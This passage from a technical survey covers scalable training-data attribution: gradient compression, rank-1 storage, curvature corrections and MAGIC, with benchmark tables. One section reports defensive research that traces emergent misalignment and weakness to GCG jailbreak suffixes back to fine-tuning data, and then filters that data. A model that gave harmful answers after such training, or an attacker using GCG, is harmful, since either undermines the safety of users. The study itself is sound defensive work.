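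Papers usually justify random projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which a d proportional to (log n)/ε² is enough to preserve the distances between all pairs of n vectors to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, note that this guarantee doesn't extend to influence functions, because preserving distances between gradients doesn't control the effect of inverting the projected curvature matrix. They prove that without damping, d must be at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which for a large network is typically about the number of training examples.

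With damping λ, the required d depends instead on the effective dimension, the sum of μ/(μ + λ) over the matrix's eigenvalues μ. For eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 and λ = 1, this is about 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 1.5, so directions with eigenvalues far below λ add little. A plain gradient dot product involves no inverse, so this requirement doesn't apply to it.

### Projecting without a huge matrix

The matrix P can be a bigger problem than the gradients. With 8,192 rows and a billion columns, it would take up 16 terabytes, and projecting a single gradient would require 8 trillion multiplications.

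CountSketch is a kind of random projection that takes much less computation. It randomly assigns each entry of the gradient to one of d buckets, gives it a random sign and adds up the entries in each bucket. Each entry goes into just one bucket, so the amount of computation no longer depends on d. Suppose the gradient is (3, −1, 2, 5), with the first and third entries in one bucket and the other two in a second. If only the third entry gets a minus sign, the sketch is (3 − 2, −1 + 5) = (1, 4). A query gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0), so the estimated dot product is 1, while the true value is 3. With a plus sign on the third entry, the estimate would have been 5, so the average over the two signs is correct.

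*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work further by first discarding most of the gradient. It keeps the same random subset of entries for every example and applies a sparse projection like CountSketch to them. The paper tests this with TRAK on a network that generates piano music. The table shows the LDS and the compression time. The first row is a fast form of dense projection used in TRAK's own code.

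| Compression | LDS at d = 2,048 | LDS at d = 8,192 | Time at d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast dense projection | 0.291 | 0.401 | 270 s |
| Sparse projection | 0.306 | 0.386 | 21 s |
| Random subset, then sparse projection (GraSS) | 0.284 | 0.341 | 2.7 s |
| Random subset only | 0.128 | 0.147 | 0.5 s |

At the smaller size, GraSS is far faster than dense projection and its LDS is almost as high. At the larger size it is 100 times as fast, but its LDS is 15% lower. Keeping a random subset of the gradient's entries works badly here, though on a small digit classifier its LDS came within 0.03 of dense projection's at d = 2,048. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues say no good theory yet explains why it works as well as it does. *FlashSketch* (2026) replaces the sparse projection in GraSS with a version that runs up to 3.2 times as fast, with similar accuracy.

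### Using the structure of a layer's gradient

The gradient of a linear layer has a simple structure that these methods don't use. Let a be a single input vector to the layer, and δ the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient is the outer product of δ and a, the matrix with δ_i a_j in row i, column j. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore (a·a')(δ·δ'), where a' and δ' belong to the second input. In-Run Data Shapley uses this shortcut. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it replaces one dot product of length 16.8 million with two of length 4,096.

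For a text, the layer's gradient G is a sum of outer products, one per token:

G = Σ_t δ_t a_tᵀ

The dot product of two texts' gradients then has a term for every *pair* of tokens:

G·G' = Σ_s Σ_t (a_s·a'_t)(δ_s·δ'_t)

Two texts of 512 tokens have 262,144 token pairs, which require about 2.1 billion multiplications, 128 times as many as multiplying the full gradients entry by entry. The vectors for each token also take up more space as the text gets longer, and at 2,048 tokens they need as much as the full gradient. This form helps with images or very short texts, but long texts need another method.

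The solution is to project the two sides separately:

P_out G P_inᵀ = Σ_t (P_out δ_t)(P_in a_t)ᵀ

If P_out and P_in have 64 rows each, we project every a_t and δ_t to 64 numbers, take the outer product of each pair and sum over t. This gives a 64 × 64 matrix, or 4,096 numbers for the layer, without building the full gradient. The two projection matrices hold about 524,000 numbers in total, while a single dense matrix that projected the full gradient to 4,096 numbers would hold 69 billion.

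Garima and colleagues described this in an appendix to the TracIn paper, and Choe and colleagues developed it into LoGra, a method for large language models. LoGra adds three small layers alongside each linear layer. The first multiplies the input by P_in, the second has all its weights set to zero, and the third maps back to the output using P_out. Because of the zeros, the added layers don't change the model's output, but the second layer's gradient is the 64 × 64 matrix we want, so ordinary training software can calculate it.

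Projecting each side separately can add noise. Suppose two single-token gradients have identical inputs but unrelated errors, with all vectors of length 1, so that a·a' = 1, δ·δ' = 0 and the true dot product of the gradients is zero. An ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers estimates it with a standard deviation of 0.016. With 64 numbers per side, the standard deviation is 0.13, because we estimate δ·δ' from only 64 numbers and then multiply by about 1. Summing over many tokens and layers should average out some of this noise. The guarantee that Hu, Hu and colleagues prove for two-sided projection has a similar drawback, since the size of each side has to grow as 1/ε² and the number of stored values therefore grows as 1/ε⁴.

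LESS, the data-selection method by Xia and colleagues, gets smaller gradients by using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The gradient for B is GAᵀ, the full gradient G with its input side multiplied by A. Since A starts out random, this is a one-sided random projection until training changes A. LESS then projects the LoRA gradients down to 8,192 numbers. For its 270,000 candidates and four checkpoints, the projected gradients take up 17.7 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Choe and colleagues note that this approach is limited to fine-tuning, whereas LoGra can also handle pretraining data.

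The GraSS paper also has a version for linear layers, called FactGraSS. It keeps a random subset of the entries of a and δ, builds a small gradient from these and applies the sparse projection. On GPT-2, its LDS was 0.236 with 4,096 numbers per layer, compared with 0.234 for LoGra, and compression took less than a third of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, FactGraSS compressed 2.7 times as many tokens per second as LoGra. But calculating and saving the gradients was only about 17% faster overall, because most of the time goes into running the model forwards and backwards, which faster projections don't speed up.

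Compressing gradients earlier can still save memory. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) applies CountSketch during backpropagation, so the full gradient of an individual example never exists in memory.

In *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoid most of backpropagation by using only the output layer's gradient. This gradient depends on the residual at each position in the text, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. Keeping only the entries for the model's 128 most likely tokens and the correct token preserved 99.6% of the residual's squared length. After compression with CountSketch, the stored data for a billion-parameter model was 28 to 112 times smaller than with RapidIn, an earlier method for compressing gradients.

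They justify the choice of layer by its large gradient, whose squared length was up to 27.8 times that of an average layer. A large gradient is weak evidence that a layer is informative, since the last layer had large gradients but gave poor results in the tests by Yeh and colleagues and by Vitel and Chhabra. The method's own tests use fairly distinct kinds of data, such as financial and medical texts, so they don't show that it can rank similar texts well.

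### Rank-1 storage

Compressed gradients are still slow to read. In a GPT-2 experiment in *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), LoGra took 211 seconds to score a batch of queries and spent 96% of that time loading stored gradients. After two-sided projection, each layer's gradient is a small matrix, for example 32 × 32. LoRIF replaces this matrix with the closest outer product of two vectors, uvᵀ, storing 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The layer's dot product between two such gradients, uvᵀ and u'v'ᵀ, is then (u·u')(v·v').

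A single outer product has the same form as the gradient for a single token, but here it is only a crude approximation of the projected gradient. For GPT-2 and OLMo-3-7B, it captured only 30% to 39% of the projected gradient's squared length on average. For the larger Apertus-70B, it captured 55% to 74%.

The loss of accuracy is substantial if nothing else changes. On GPT-2, rank-1 storage lowered the LDS from 0.208 to 0.139 at one projection size and from 0.353 to 0.207 at a larger one. LoRIF compensates by using some of the space it saves for a larger projection, as the next table shows. (A GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes. "Rank 32" means that LoRIF stores the sum of 32 outer products, and the times are for 487 queries.)

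| Method | Storage | Query time | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, large projection | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.343 |
| LoGra, medium projection | 144 GiB | 56 s | 0.214 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s | 0.207 |
| FactGraSS | 16.6 GiB | not given | 0.097 |
| LoGra, small projection | 36 GiB | 16 s | 0.137 |
| LoRIF, rank 1, smaller projection | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s | 0.139 |
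| FactGraSS, smaller projection | 4.1 GiB | not given | 0.053 |

Rank-1 storage takes about a ninth of the space for the same accuracy. FactGraSS looks weak in this comparison because it speeds up the projection but doesn't shrink what it stores. The two ideas can be combined. When Li, Le and colleagues added a learned selection of entries to LoRIF, the LDS hardly changed with 16.6 GiB of storage but fell from 0.139 to 0.114 with 4.1 GiB. All the methods in this table also correct for curvature, so the same compression might affect a plain dot product differently.

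Retraining OLMo-3-7B many times to calculate an LDS would take too much compute. Li, Le and colleagues instead took one training step on the eight top-ranked examples for a query and measured how much the probability of the query's response rose. For a training set of 2.2 million examples, LoGra used 1,639 GiB of storage, and training on its top-ranked examples raised the probability by 0.55 percentage points. One version of LoRIF used 81 GiB for a rise of 0.50 points, and another used 647 GiB for a rise of 0.99 points.

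For each of these, the first pass through the training data took about three days. Compression makes the gradients easier to store and reuse, but they still have to be calculated once.

### Tracing unsafe behaviour to ordinary data

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduce the storage and computation needed for that first pass. They want to find training examples that look harmless but make a chat model less safe. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, uses rank-1 storage with 64 numbers per layer and drops the curvature correction, so the score is a plain gradient dot product. It also uses only the last four blocks of the network, so backpropagation can stop early.

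Processing all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour on eight H100 processors, using a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. If SimpleLoRIF covers the seven linear layers in each block, it stores 1,792 numbers per example, or about 3.4 gigabytes for the whole dataset.

Their first test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For two models with this problem, they compared the gradients of the harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matching secure ones. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model, where chance is 50%. Both models had already learned the bad behaviour, so these results don't show that the method could have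 flagged the data in advance.

A second experiment did filter the data before fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. They then attacked the models with GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. For the third column, another language model chose the 20% to remove by reading the examples and rating their safety.

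| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Filtered by a language model | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The models mostly kept their performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The gradients contained useful information that was hard to get from reading the text, although 30% to 41% of the attacks still worked. All the gradients came from one small Qwen model, but the filtered data helped all three models, so the method seems to have found data that affects small models in similar ways.

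### Searching without reading everything

The simplest search calculates the query's compressed gradient and takes its dot product with every stored one. For ten million vectors of 8,192 numbers, this takes 82 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in under a second. But the vectors occupy 164 gigabytes, and a drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second needs 33 seconds to supply them. It is therefore more efficient to score many queries each time the vectors are read. In Choe and colleagues' system, scoring 256 queries at a time instead of 4 increased the number of scores per second from about 1,600 to 79,000.

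Influence functions can use the same search. We multiply the query's projected gradient once by the inverse of the projected curvature matrix, then take the dot product of the result with each stored gradient.

Nearest-neighbour search avoids reading most of the vectors. A typical index groups the stored vectors into clusters in advance. With ten million vectors in 4,000 clusters of equal size, we could compare the query with the 4,000 cluster centres and then search only the 20 closest clusters. That takes 54,000 comparisons instead of ten million. The result is approximate, since the best match may be in a cluster we skipped.

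For TracIn, Garima and colleagues suggest joining an example's gradients from all the checkpoints into one long vector and loading these vectors into a standard search library. To include the learning rate η_i of each checkpoint i, we can multiply that checkpoint's gradients by √η_i for both the training examples and the query. The dot product of a training example's long vector and the query's is then the TracInCP score.

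Many libraries search for the vectors closest to the query, which aren't always those with the largest dot product. For vectors of length 1 the two rankings are the same, because the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(g, g'). These libraries can therefore search by cosine if the gradients are normalised, but unnormalised dot products need an index designed for them. To find the strongest opponents, we can search again with −g' as the query.

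A nearest-neighbour index that groups gradients into clusters may miss many good matches, because clusters help most when related vectors are much closer together than unrelated ones, and gradient cosines are often small. The search also returns only the highest-ranked examples, which is enough to explain a prediction but not to add up the scores of a whole dataset.

Rank-1 storage doesn't fit a standard index either. Such an index searches by a single dot product, but Garima and colleagues noticed that if we store two projected factors separately, the score is a product of two dot products. To use an index with LoRIF, we would have to expand each layer's 64 numbers back into 1,024, which would undo the storage saving. LoRIF therefore reads its whole collection for every batch of queries.

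A sensible compromise is to use short vectors to find perhaps 1,000 candidates, then recalculate their full gradients to rank them exactly. This would remove the projection noise from the final ranking, though it couldn't recover an example the first search missed.

### Training an encoder to imitate gradients

Influcoder (Kachler et al.) replaces the stored gradients with vectors from a small text encoder. It calculates gradient cosines for a sample of training and query examples, using LoRA gradients compressed with CountSketch. It then trains the encoder so that the cosines between its vectors follow the same ranking. After that, a new example needs only one pass through the encoder and no gradient.

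Influcoder learns from gradient cosines, whereas AirRep learns from the measured losses of retrained models. Influcoder therefore takes much less compute to train, but it will also tend to reproduce any errors in the cosines.

Influcoder's encoder with 68 million parameters processed examples 35 times as fast as LoGra when the target was the language model Qwen3-4B. The smallest encoder stores 512 numbers per example, regardless of the target's size. Including the time to train the encoder, Influcoder took less total time than LoGra after about 25,000 examples, even when LoGra used a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters.

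Kachler and colleagues also tested whether the method could find 66 toxic examples among 10,000 chat examples. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Method | Area under the curve | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.659 | 4,801 s |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 126 s, plus 247 s of setup |
| Same encoder, without the training | 0.544 | 126 s |

Training on gradient cosines therefore closed most of the gap between ordinary text similarity and LESS. Another test measured how many of the training examples stating a particular fact appeared in each method's top 50 results. Influcoder found 46%, compared with 50% for LESS and 28% for the untrained encoder.

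The paper's main ranking test is less informative about individual queries. It averages each training example's score over 800 queries before comparing the rankings, so an encoder could do well by learning which examples have high scores in general.

Influcoder's biggest weakness is that its accuracy drops significantly on kinds of data that the encoder didn't see in training. Kachler and colleagues recommend LESS or LoGra for collections that might contain any kind of data. They leave combining Influcoder with a nearest-neighbour index to future work, although its short vectors and cosine scores are well suited to one.

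## What is lost when curvature and later training steps are ignored?

The gradient dot product describes how much a single step on z would lower the loss on z'. When we use it to predict what would happen if the model were trained without z, it leaves out that the other training examples keep some parameters in place much more firmly than others, and that every training step after the one on z responds to the change z made.

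### How the inverse Hessian changes a ranking

Suppose a model has two parameters and a diagonal Hessian with entries 10 and 0.1, so the training loss curves steeply in the first parameter and only slightly in the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1), training example A's is (1, 0), and training example B's is (0, 0.5).

The dot product gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.5. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the first entry by 10 and the second by 0.1, so A now scores 0.1 and B scores 5. The ranking reverses because the loss on the other examples rises quickly when the first parameter moves, so removing A shifts that parameter's best value only slightly. The second parameter can move a long way before the other examples' gradients make up for B's missing gradient.

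Damping adds a constant λ to both entries of the Hessian, which gradually restores the original order:

| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.455 |
| 9.8 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |

At λ = 100, A scores 1.8 times as high as B, close to the dot product's ratio of 2. When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue of H, H + λI is almost λI, so the damped influence function is nearly a gradient dot product divided by λ.

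Users sometimes have little choice but to set the damping term λ high. A network's Hessian usually has some negative eigenvalues, and the quadratic approximation has no minimum unless λ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative one. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found an eigenvalue of about −5 in an image classifier. With damping above 5, curvature far below 5 would hardly affect the scores. Many methods avoid this problem by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

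Even a method that uses curvature can end up close to the dot product. Wei and colleagues found that scores from DataInf typically had a cosine above 0.95 with gradient dot products. DataInf saves computation by inverting a separate damped matrix for each training example and averaging the inverses, when it should average first and then invert. Each of these inverses is

(1/λ)(I − ggᵀ/(λ + ‖g‖²))

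which differs from I/λ only in the direction of g. Averaged over many examples with different gradients, these corrections are small in most directions, which is probably why DataInf behaves like a first-order method.

### What later steps do to an earlier change

Suppose a training step has shifted the parameters by s in a direction where the loss has curvature h. At the next step, the gradient in that direction differs by hs from what it would have been, so with learning rate η the step moves the parameters back by ηhs, leaving a shift of (1 − ηh)s. After k steps, the remaining shift is (1 − ηh)^k s.

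With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a shift in a direction with curvature h = 1 shrinks by a tenth at each step, so 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. After the same 50 steps, 95% of the shift remains if h = 0.01, and it grows to 117 times its original size if h = −1.

In a model with many parameters, the matrix I − ηH plays the role of 1 − ηh. If we left z out of step t only, the predicted rise in the query's loss at the end of training would be

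η_t g'_T·(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) g_t

Here g'_T is the query's gradient at the final parameters, H_t is the Hessian for the batch at step t, and the formula leaves out the batch-size factor. TracIn replaces the whole product of matrices with the identity and uses the query's gradient at step t instead of g'_T.

Schioppa and colleagues object that TracIn simply adds up its terms, so their order makes no difference. If we changed the weight of z at one step, TracIn's sum would change in only one term, although all the later steps would change too. They derive the missing part. Let S_t be the change in the parameters just before step t per unit of extra weight on z. For plain gradient descent,

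S_T = −Σ η_t g_t − Σ η_t H_t S_t, over the steps t = 0, …, T − 1

TracIn includes only the first sum. This is a mistake only if we read the scores as the effects of removing examples.

### How the length of training matters

We can combine curvature and later steps in one formula. Suppose that z contributes the same gradient at each of T steps. In a direction of curvature h, the total effect per unit of gradient is

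η[1 + (1 − ηh) + … + (1 − ηh)^(T−1)] = (1 − (1 − ηh)^T)/h

When ηhT is small, hardly any of the effect disappears and the total is close to ηT, which is the same for every direction, as in the dot product. When ηhT is large (and ηh is below 1), the early contributions almost vanish and the total is close to 1/h, as in the inverse Hessian. The table shows the totals for η = 0.1 and T = 50.

| Curvature h | Dot product, ηT | Actual total | Inverse Hessian, 1/h | Damped inverse, λ = 0.2 |
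|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 4.88 | 100 | 4.76 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.18 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.83 |

The dot product is about five times too large in the steepest direction, and the undamped inverse Hessian is about 20 times too large in the flattest one. The inverse Hessian describes where the parameters would eventually settle, but after 50 steps they have barely begun to move in that flattest direction.

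The last column uses λ = 1/(ηT). In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that this amount of damping roughly reproduces the formula. Damping therefore acts much like a limit on the length of training, and should be heavier when training is shorter.

The ranking of A and B also depends on how long training runs. If their gradients stay constant and η = 0.01, A has the larger total effect for the first 16 steps, and B overtakes it at step 17. After 1,000 steps, the totals are 0.1 for A and 3.2 for B.

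Short training and flat directions thus favour first-order scores, but the advantage shifts to second-order scores as training gets longer and the directions get steeper. The curvature that matters is in the directions where the training and query gradients overlap. These directions may be steep, so the fact that most eigenvalues of a network's Hessian are close to zero, as Schioppa and colleagues note, does not necessarily favour the dot product.

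### Following training in segments

Bae and colleagues turn the formula into an attribution method called SOURCE. They divide training into a few segments, such as early, middle and late, and treat the average gradient, Hessian and learning rate as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, the effect of z in a direction of curvature h is the total above, with e^(−ηhK) replacing (1 − ηh)^K. They then multiply this effect by e^(−ηhK) for each later segment to account for how much of it survives.

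For example, suppose z appears only in the first of two 50-step segments, with η = 0.1. The second segment reduces z's effect only from 4.88 to 4.64 in the direction with h = 0.01, but from 0.99 to 0.007 in the direction with h = 1. SOURCE can therefore estimate how much the data from an early stage, such as pretraining, still matters after later training on other data, whereas ordinary influence functions cannot separate the stages.

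In the main experiments, SOURCE used six checkpoints in three segments, which takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same Hessian approximation. SOURCE doesn't need a record of which batches contained z, because it estimates the average effect over random data orders.

In one experiment, Bae and colleagues corrupted part of the training data and trained models for only three epochs, which left them far from converged. TracIn predicted the outputs of retrained models better than influence functions did, although influence functions had done better with models closer to convergence. The formula would lead us to expect this reversal. SOURCE predicted the retrained models' outputs better than both methods.

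Bae and colleagues also tested HYDRA, an earlier method that follows training but sets the Hessian to zero at every step. Like TracIn, HYDRA ignores curvature, but it uses the query's gradient at the end of training. They concluded from this test on a clothing-image dataset that an accurate Hessian is important for good attribution.

### Calculating the exact derivative

SOURCE still relies on averages and an approximate Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the exact derivative of the query's final loss with respect to the weight of every training example. For plain gradient descent, the calculation goes backwards through training:

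1. Start with the query's gradient at the final parameters.
2. Load the parameters and batch from the last training step. For each example in the batch, take the dot product of its gradient with the query's gradient and multiply by η (and by 1/b if the step averages over b examples). This is the example's contribution through that step.
3. Multiply the query's gradient by I − ηH for that step, and use the result as the query's gradient for the step before.
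4. Continue to the first step, then add up each example's contributions.

Step 3 is what TracIn lacks. For Adam, the calculation also tracks how each step affects the optimiser's running averages.

One backward pass scores the whole training set for only one query. It takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one processor for a small CIFAR-10 network. A thousand queries would take as much computation as several thousand training runs, whereas a method that stores training gradients computes only one new gradient per query and checkpoint.

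MAGIC predicts how one particular training run would have changed if some examples had been left out, with the same initial parameters and data order. When Ilyas and Engstrom left out random 1% subsets and retrained, the LDS was 0.96 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.97 for the fine-tuned Gemma-2B language model. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%.

This decline is expected because an exact derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, and removing the example is a larger change. The earlier one-parameter model with two copies of one example is an extreme case. Deleting one copy lowered the output by 0.013, while the exact derivative predicts a fall of 0.00045. The prediction is about 30 times too small because deleting one copy removes half the data.

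The method also requires training to be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect on the output. Many standard training procedures are not smooth enough and need changes. One workaround is to start the attribution after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves out the effect of data used earlier.

### How far ahead can we follow a change?

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on small language models that they trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. With an 86-million-parameter model, attribution over the full run of 30,518 steps failed, and about 45% of the scores overflowed. The derivative that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Growth of 0.4% per step multiplies a number by about 10⁵³ over the run, while the usual 32-bit format can hold numbers only up to about 3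 × 10³⁸.

Limiting the size of the derivative prevented the overflow but didn't make the scores useful. The LDS was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, neither clearly better than chance. Adding a larger constant inside Adam's square root, a common way to make training smoother, kept the model from learning the arithmetic task at all.

Attribution worked much better over short windows of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained each for another 100 steps and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was 0.86 for the checkpoint where the model was just starting to solve the test problems, and 0.99 for the other three. For the smaller model, in windows with 256 blocks of text per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400.

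The gradient dot product at the start of a window did badly even over these short periods, with an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21 in six windows, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of later steps, because MAGIC also accounts for the AdamW optimiser and the dot product doesn't.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the effect of the optimiser separately. They trained several models with AdamW, then repeated the training with one example left out of a single step and everything else unchanged. They compared the measured effects with two predictions that account for the later steps, one using the formula for plain gradient descent and the other using a version for AdamW. The table shows the rank correlations between the predicted and measured effects.

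| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula always did better, but lowering the learning rate also helped a lot. Deng and colleagues explain that the prediction treats each update as linear, which causes a small error at every step. A higher learning rate makes each error larger, and a longer remaining run lets more of them build up. When they used the scores to select training data, looking a small or moderate number of steps ahead worked at least as well as following the whole run.

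Schioppa and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about influence functions. They prove that convexity is less essential than people often assume, because if the Hessian at a stationary point is invertible, a slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point nearby, where the influence function predicts it. But retraining may not lead there, because two runs with slightly different data can drift apart. In their experiments, predictions became less accurate as training continued, even without randomness. They therefore recommend using the scores to choose examples for a few steps of fine-tuning, which in their tests corrected individual mistakes.

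Even accurate predictions may apply to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size or the optimiser but kept the same blocks of text, the rankings of those blocks had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 across runs. Patterns across kinds of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples, for instance, were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

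The average score of the worked examples was close to zero, but after further training without any of them, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after random deletion of the same amount of data. A category's average score was therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing all of it, and its share of the extreme scores was more informative. Among the four kinds of arithmetic data, the more overrepresented a kind was among the most helpful blocks, the more its removal lowered the number of problems solved.

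### Training the finished model further

Someone who has only the finished model can't follow the steps that produced it. Wei and colleagues instead ask how *further* training would differ without z, and derive both the dot product and the damped influence function as approximations to the answer. To test these approximations, they trained finished models further, both on the full data and with each of 50 or 100 training examples left out in turn. They averaged the results over 100 random data orders and subtracted the change that further training causes by itself.

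To leave z out, they subtracted a small share of its loss from every batch, so the change affected every step, as in the formula for the total effect. The results partly match that formula. The dot product agreed well with the measured effects at first, but the agreement faded with further training. For influence functions, the agreement was steadier and sometimes improved. The dot product generally did better than the gradient cosine, as expected, since the derivation gives no reason to divide by the gradient norms.

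Surprisingly, influence functions never agreed with further training as closely as the dot product did at its best. The further training may have been too short for their agreement to reach that level, or their approximations to the curvature may have been too rough. All the methods also did much worse on photos and film reviews than on tables of numerical data, so the dot product's closer agreement early in the further training doesn't mean it was accurate for every kind of model.

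Wei and colleagues suggest adjusting the damping to combine the strengths of both kinds of score. They also derive a correction for finished models that haven't converged, which roughly replaces z's gradient at the final parameters with its gradient after further training on all the data. They leave this correction out of their main experiments to match existing methods, so those experiments don't show how much it would help.

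## When does gradient similarity match or beat second-order methods in experiments?

In published experiments, gradient dot products and cosines have sometimes matched methods that correct for curvature and sometimes done far worse. The result depends heavily on what the experiment measures.

### What the tests ask

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the outputs of retrained models. Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced it in *TRAK*. For one query, the calculation has four steps:

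1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, for example 100 subsets with half the examples each.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query, such as the log-odds of the right label. (Park and colleagues average five models per subset to reduce noise.)
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs.

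Suppose a method gives four training examples, A, B, C and D, scores of 3, 1, 0.5 and −2 for one query. Summing the scores gives predictions of 4, 1, 1.5 and −1.5 for the subsets AB, AD, BC and CD. If the retrained models' outputs are 2.0, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.3, the method ranks AD and BC in the wrong order, and its LDS for this query is 0.8. The method's overall LDS is the average over many queries.

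Other tests use only part of the ranking. A removal test deletes the top-ranked examples for a query, retrains the model and measures how much the output changes. A cleaning test scores the training set against a whole validation set, deletes the lowest-scoring examples and checks whether accuracy improves. A retrieval test checks whether the top-ranked examples include ones the experimenter already considers relevant, such as texts stating the fact in question.

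A method can do very well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose only ten training examples affect a query, each by the same amount, and a method correctly gives each of them a score of 1 but gives the other 10,000 examples random scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. The method ranks the right ten examples highest, so it would be perfect in a removal test. But its LDS would be only about 0.3, because each subset contains about 5,000 irrelevant examples, and the sum of their random scores varies more between subsets than the sum of the real effects.

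### Predicting retrained models

TRAK treats a trained network as if it were a logistic regression. It takes the log-odds of the right label, f = log(p/(1 − p)), as the output and replaces the network with a linear approximation around the final parameters. The output gradients ∇f then act as the inputs of the logistic regression. TRAK shortens each of them by random projection to a vector φ and uses a standard formula for the effect of deleting one example from a logistic regression. After Park and colleagues dropped two factors that didn't improve the results, the score became

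score(z, z') = (1 − p) φ'·C⁻¹φ, where C = Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ over the training examples

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the label of z. C plays the role of the Hessian. It is large in directions where many training examples have large gradients, so its inverse reduces the weight of those directions. TRAK averages the result over several models trained on different random subsets. It can also set the smallest scores to zero, which helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on two-class tasks.

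The loss gradient is g = −(1 − p)∇f, so without C⁻¹ the score from one model would be a projected gradient dot product, apart from a factor that is the same for every training example. When Park and colleagues removed C⁻¹ on networks that tell cats from dogs, the LDS fell from 0.499 to 0.056. Nothing else changed, so this is strong evidence that C⁻¹ matters for predicting retrained models.

The next table shows their main comparison with earlier methods, with the number of trained models used for each score in brackets. QNLI is a language task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

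| Task | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.203 (5) | 0.056 (100) | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) |

GAS, which normalises TracIn's gradients, was generally indistinguishable from TracIn. Normalising had made a large difference in Hanawa and colleagues' tests of whether the top example belonged to the right class, but it did not improve the LDS here.

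The table doesn't show a general advantage for second-order methods, since influence functions did about as badly as TracIn. The influence functions covered only the last layer, because the calculation diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. When Park and colleagues restricted TRAK to last-layer features, its LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.413 to 0.120. The number of models also mattered for TRAK, which scored 0.096 on cats and dogs with one model and about 0.5 with 100. TracIn reached only 0.056 with 100.

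These results are from 2023, and the gap between TracIn and second-order methods was smaller in later comparisons, such as the experiments on learned layer weights and those by Sun and colleagues. Bae and colleagues found that TracIn beat influence functions after very short training. For models trained longer, methods that correct for curvature across many layers have usually had the higher LDS.

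### Cleaning a dataset

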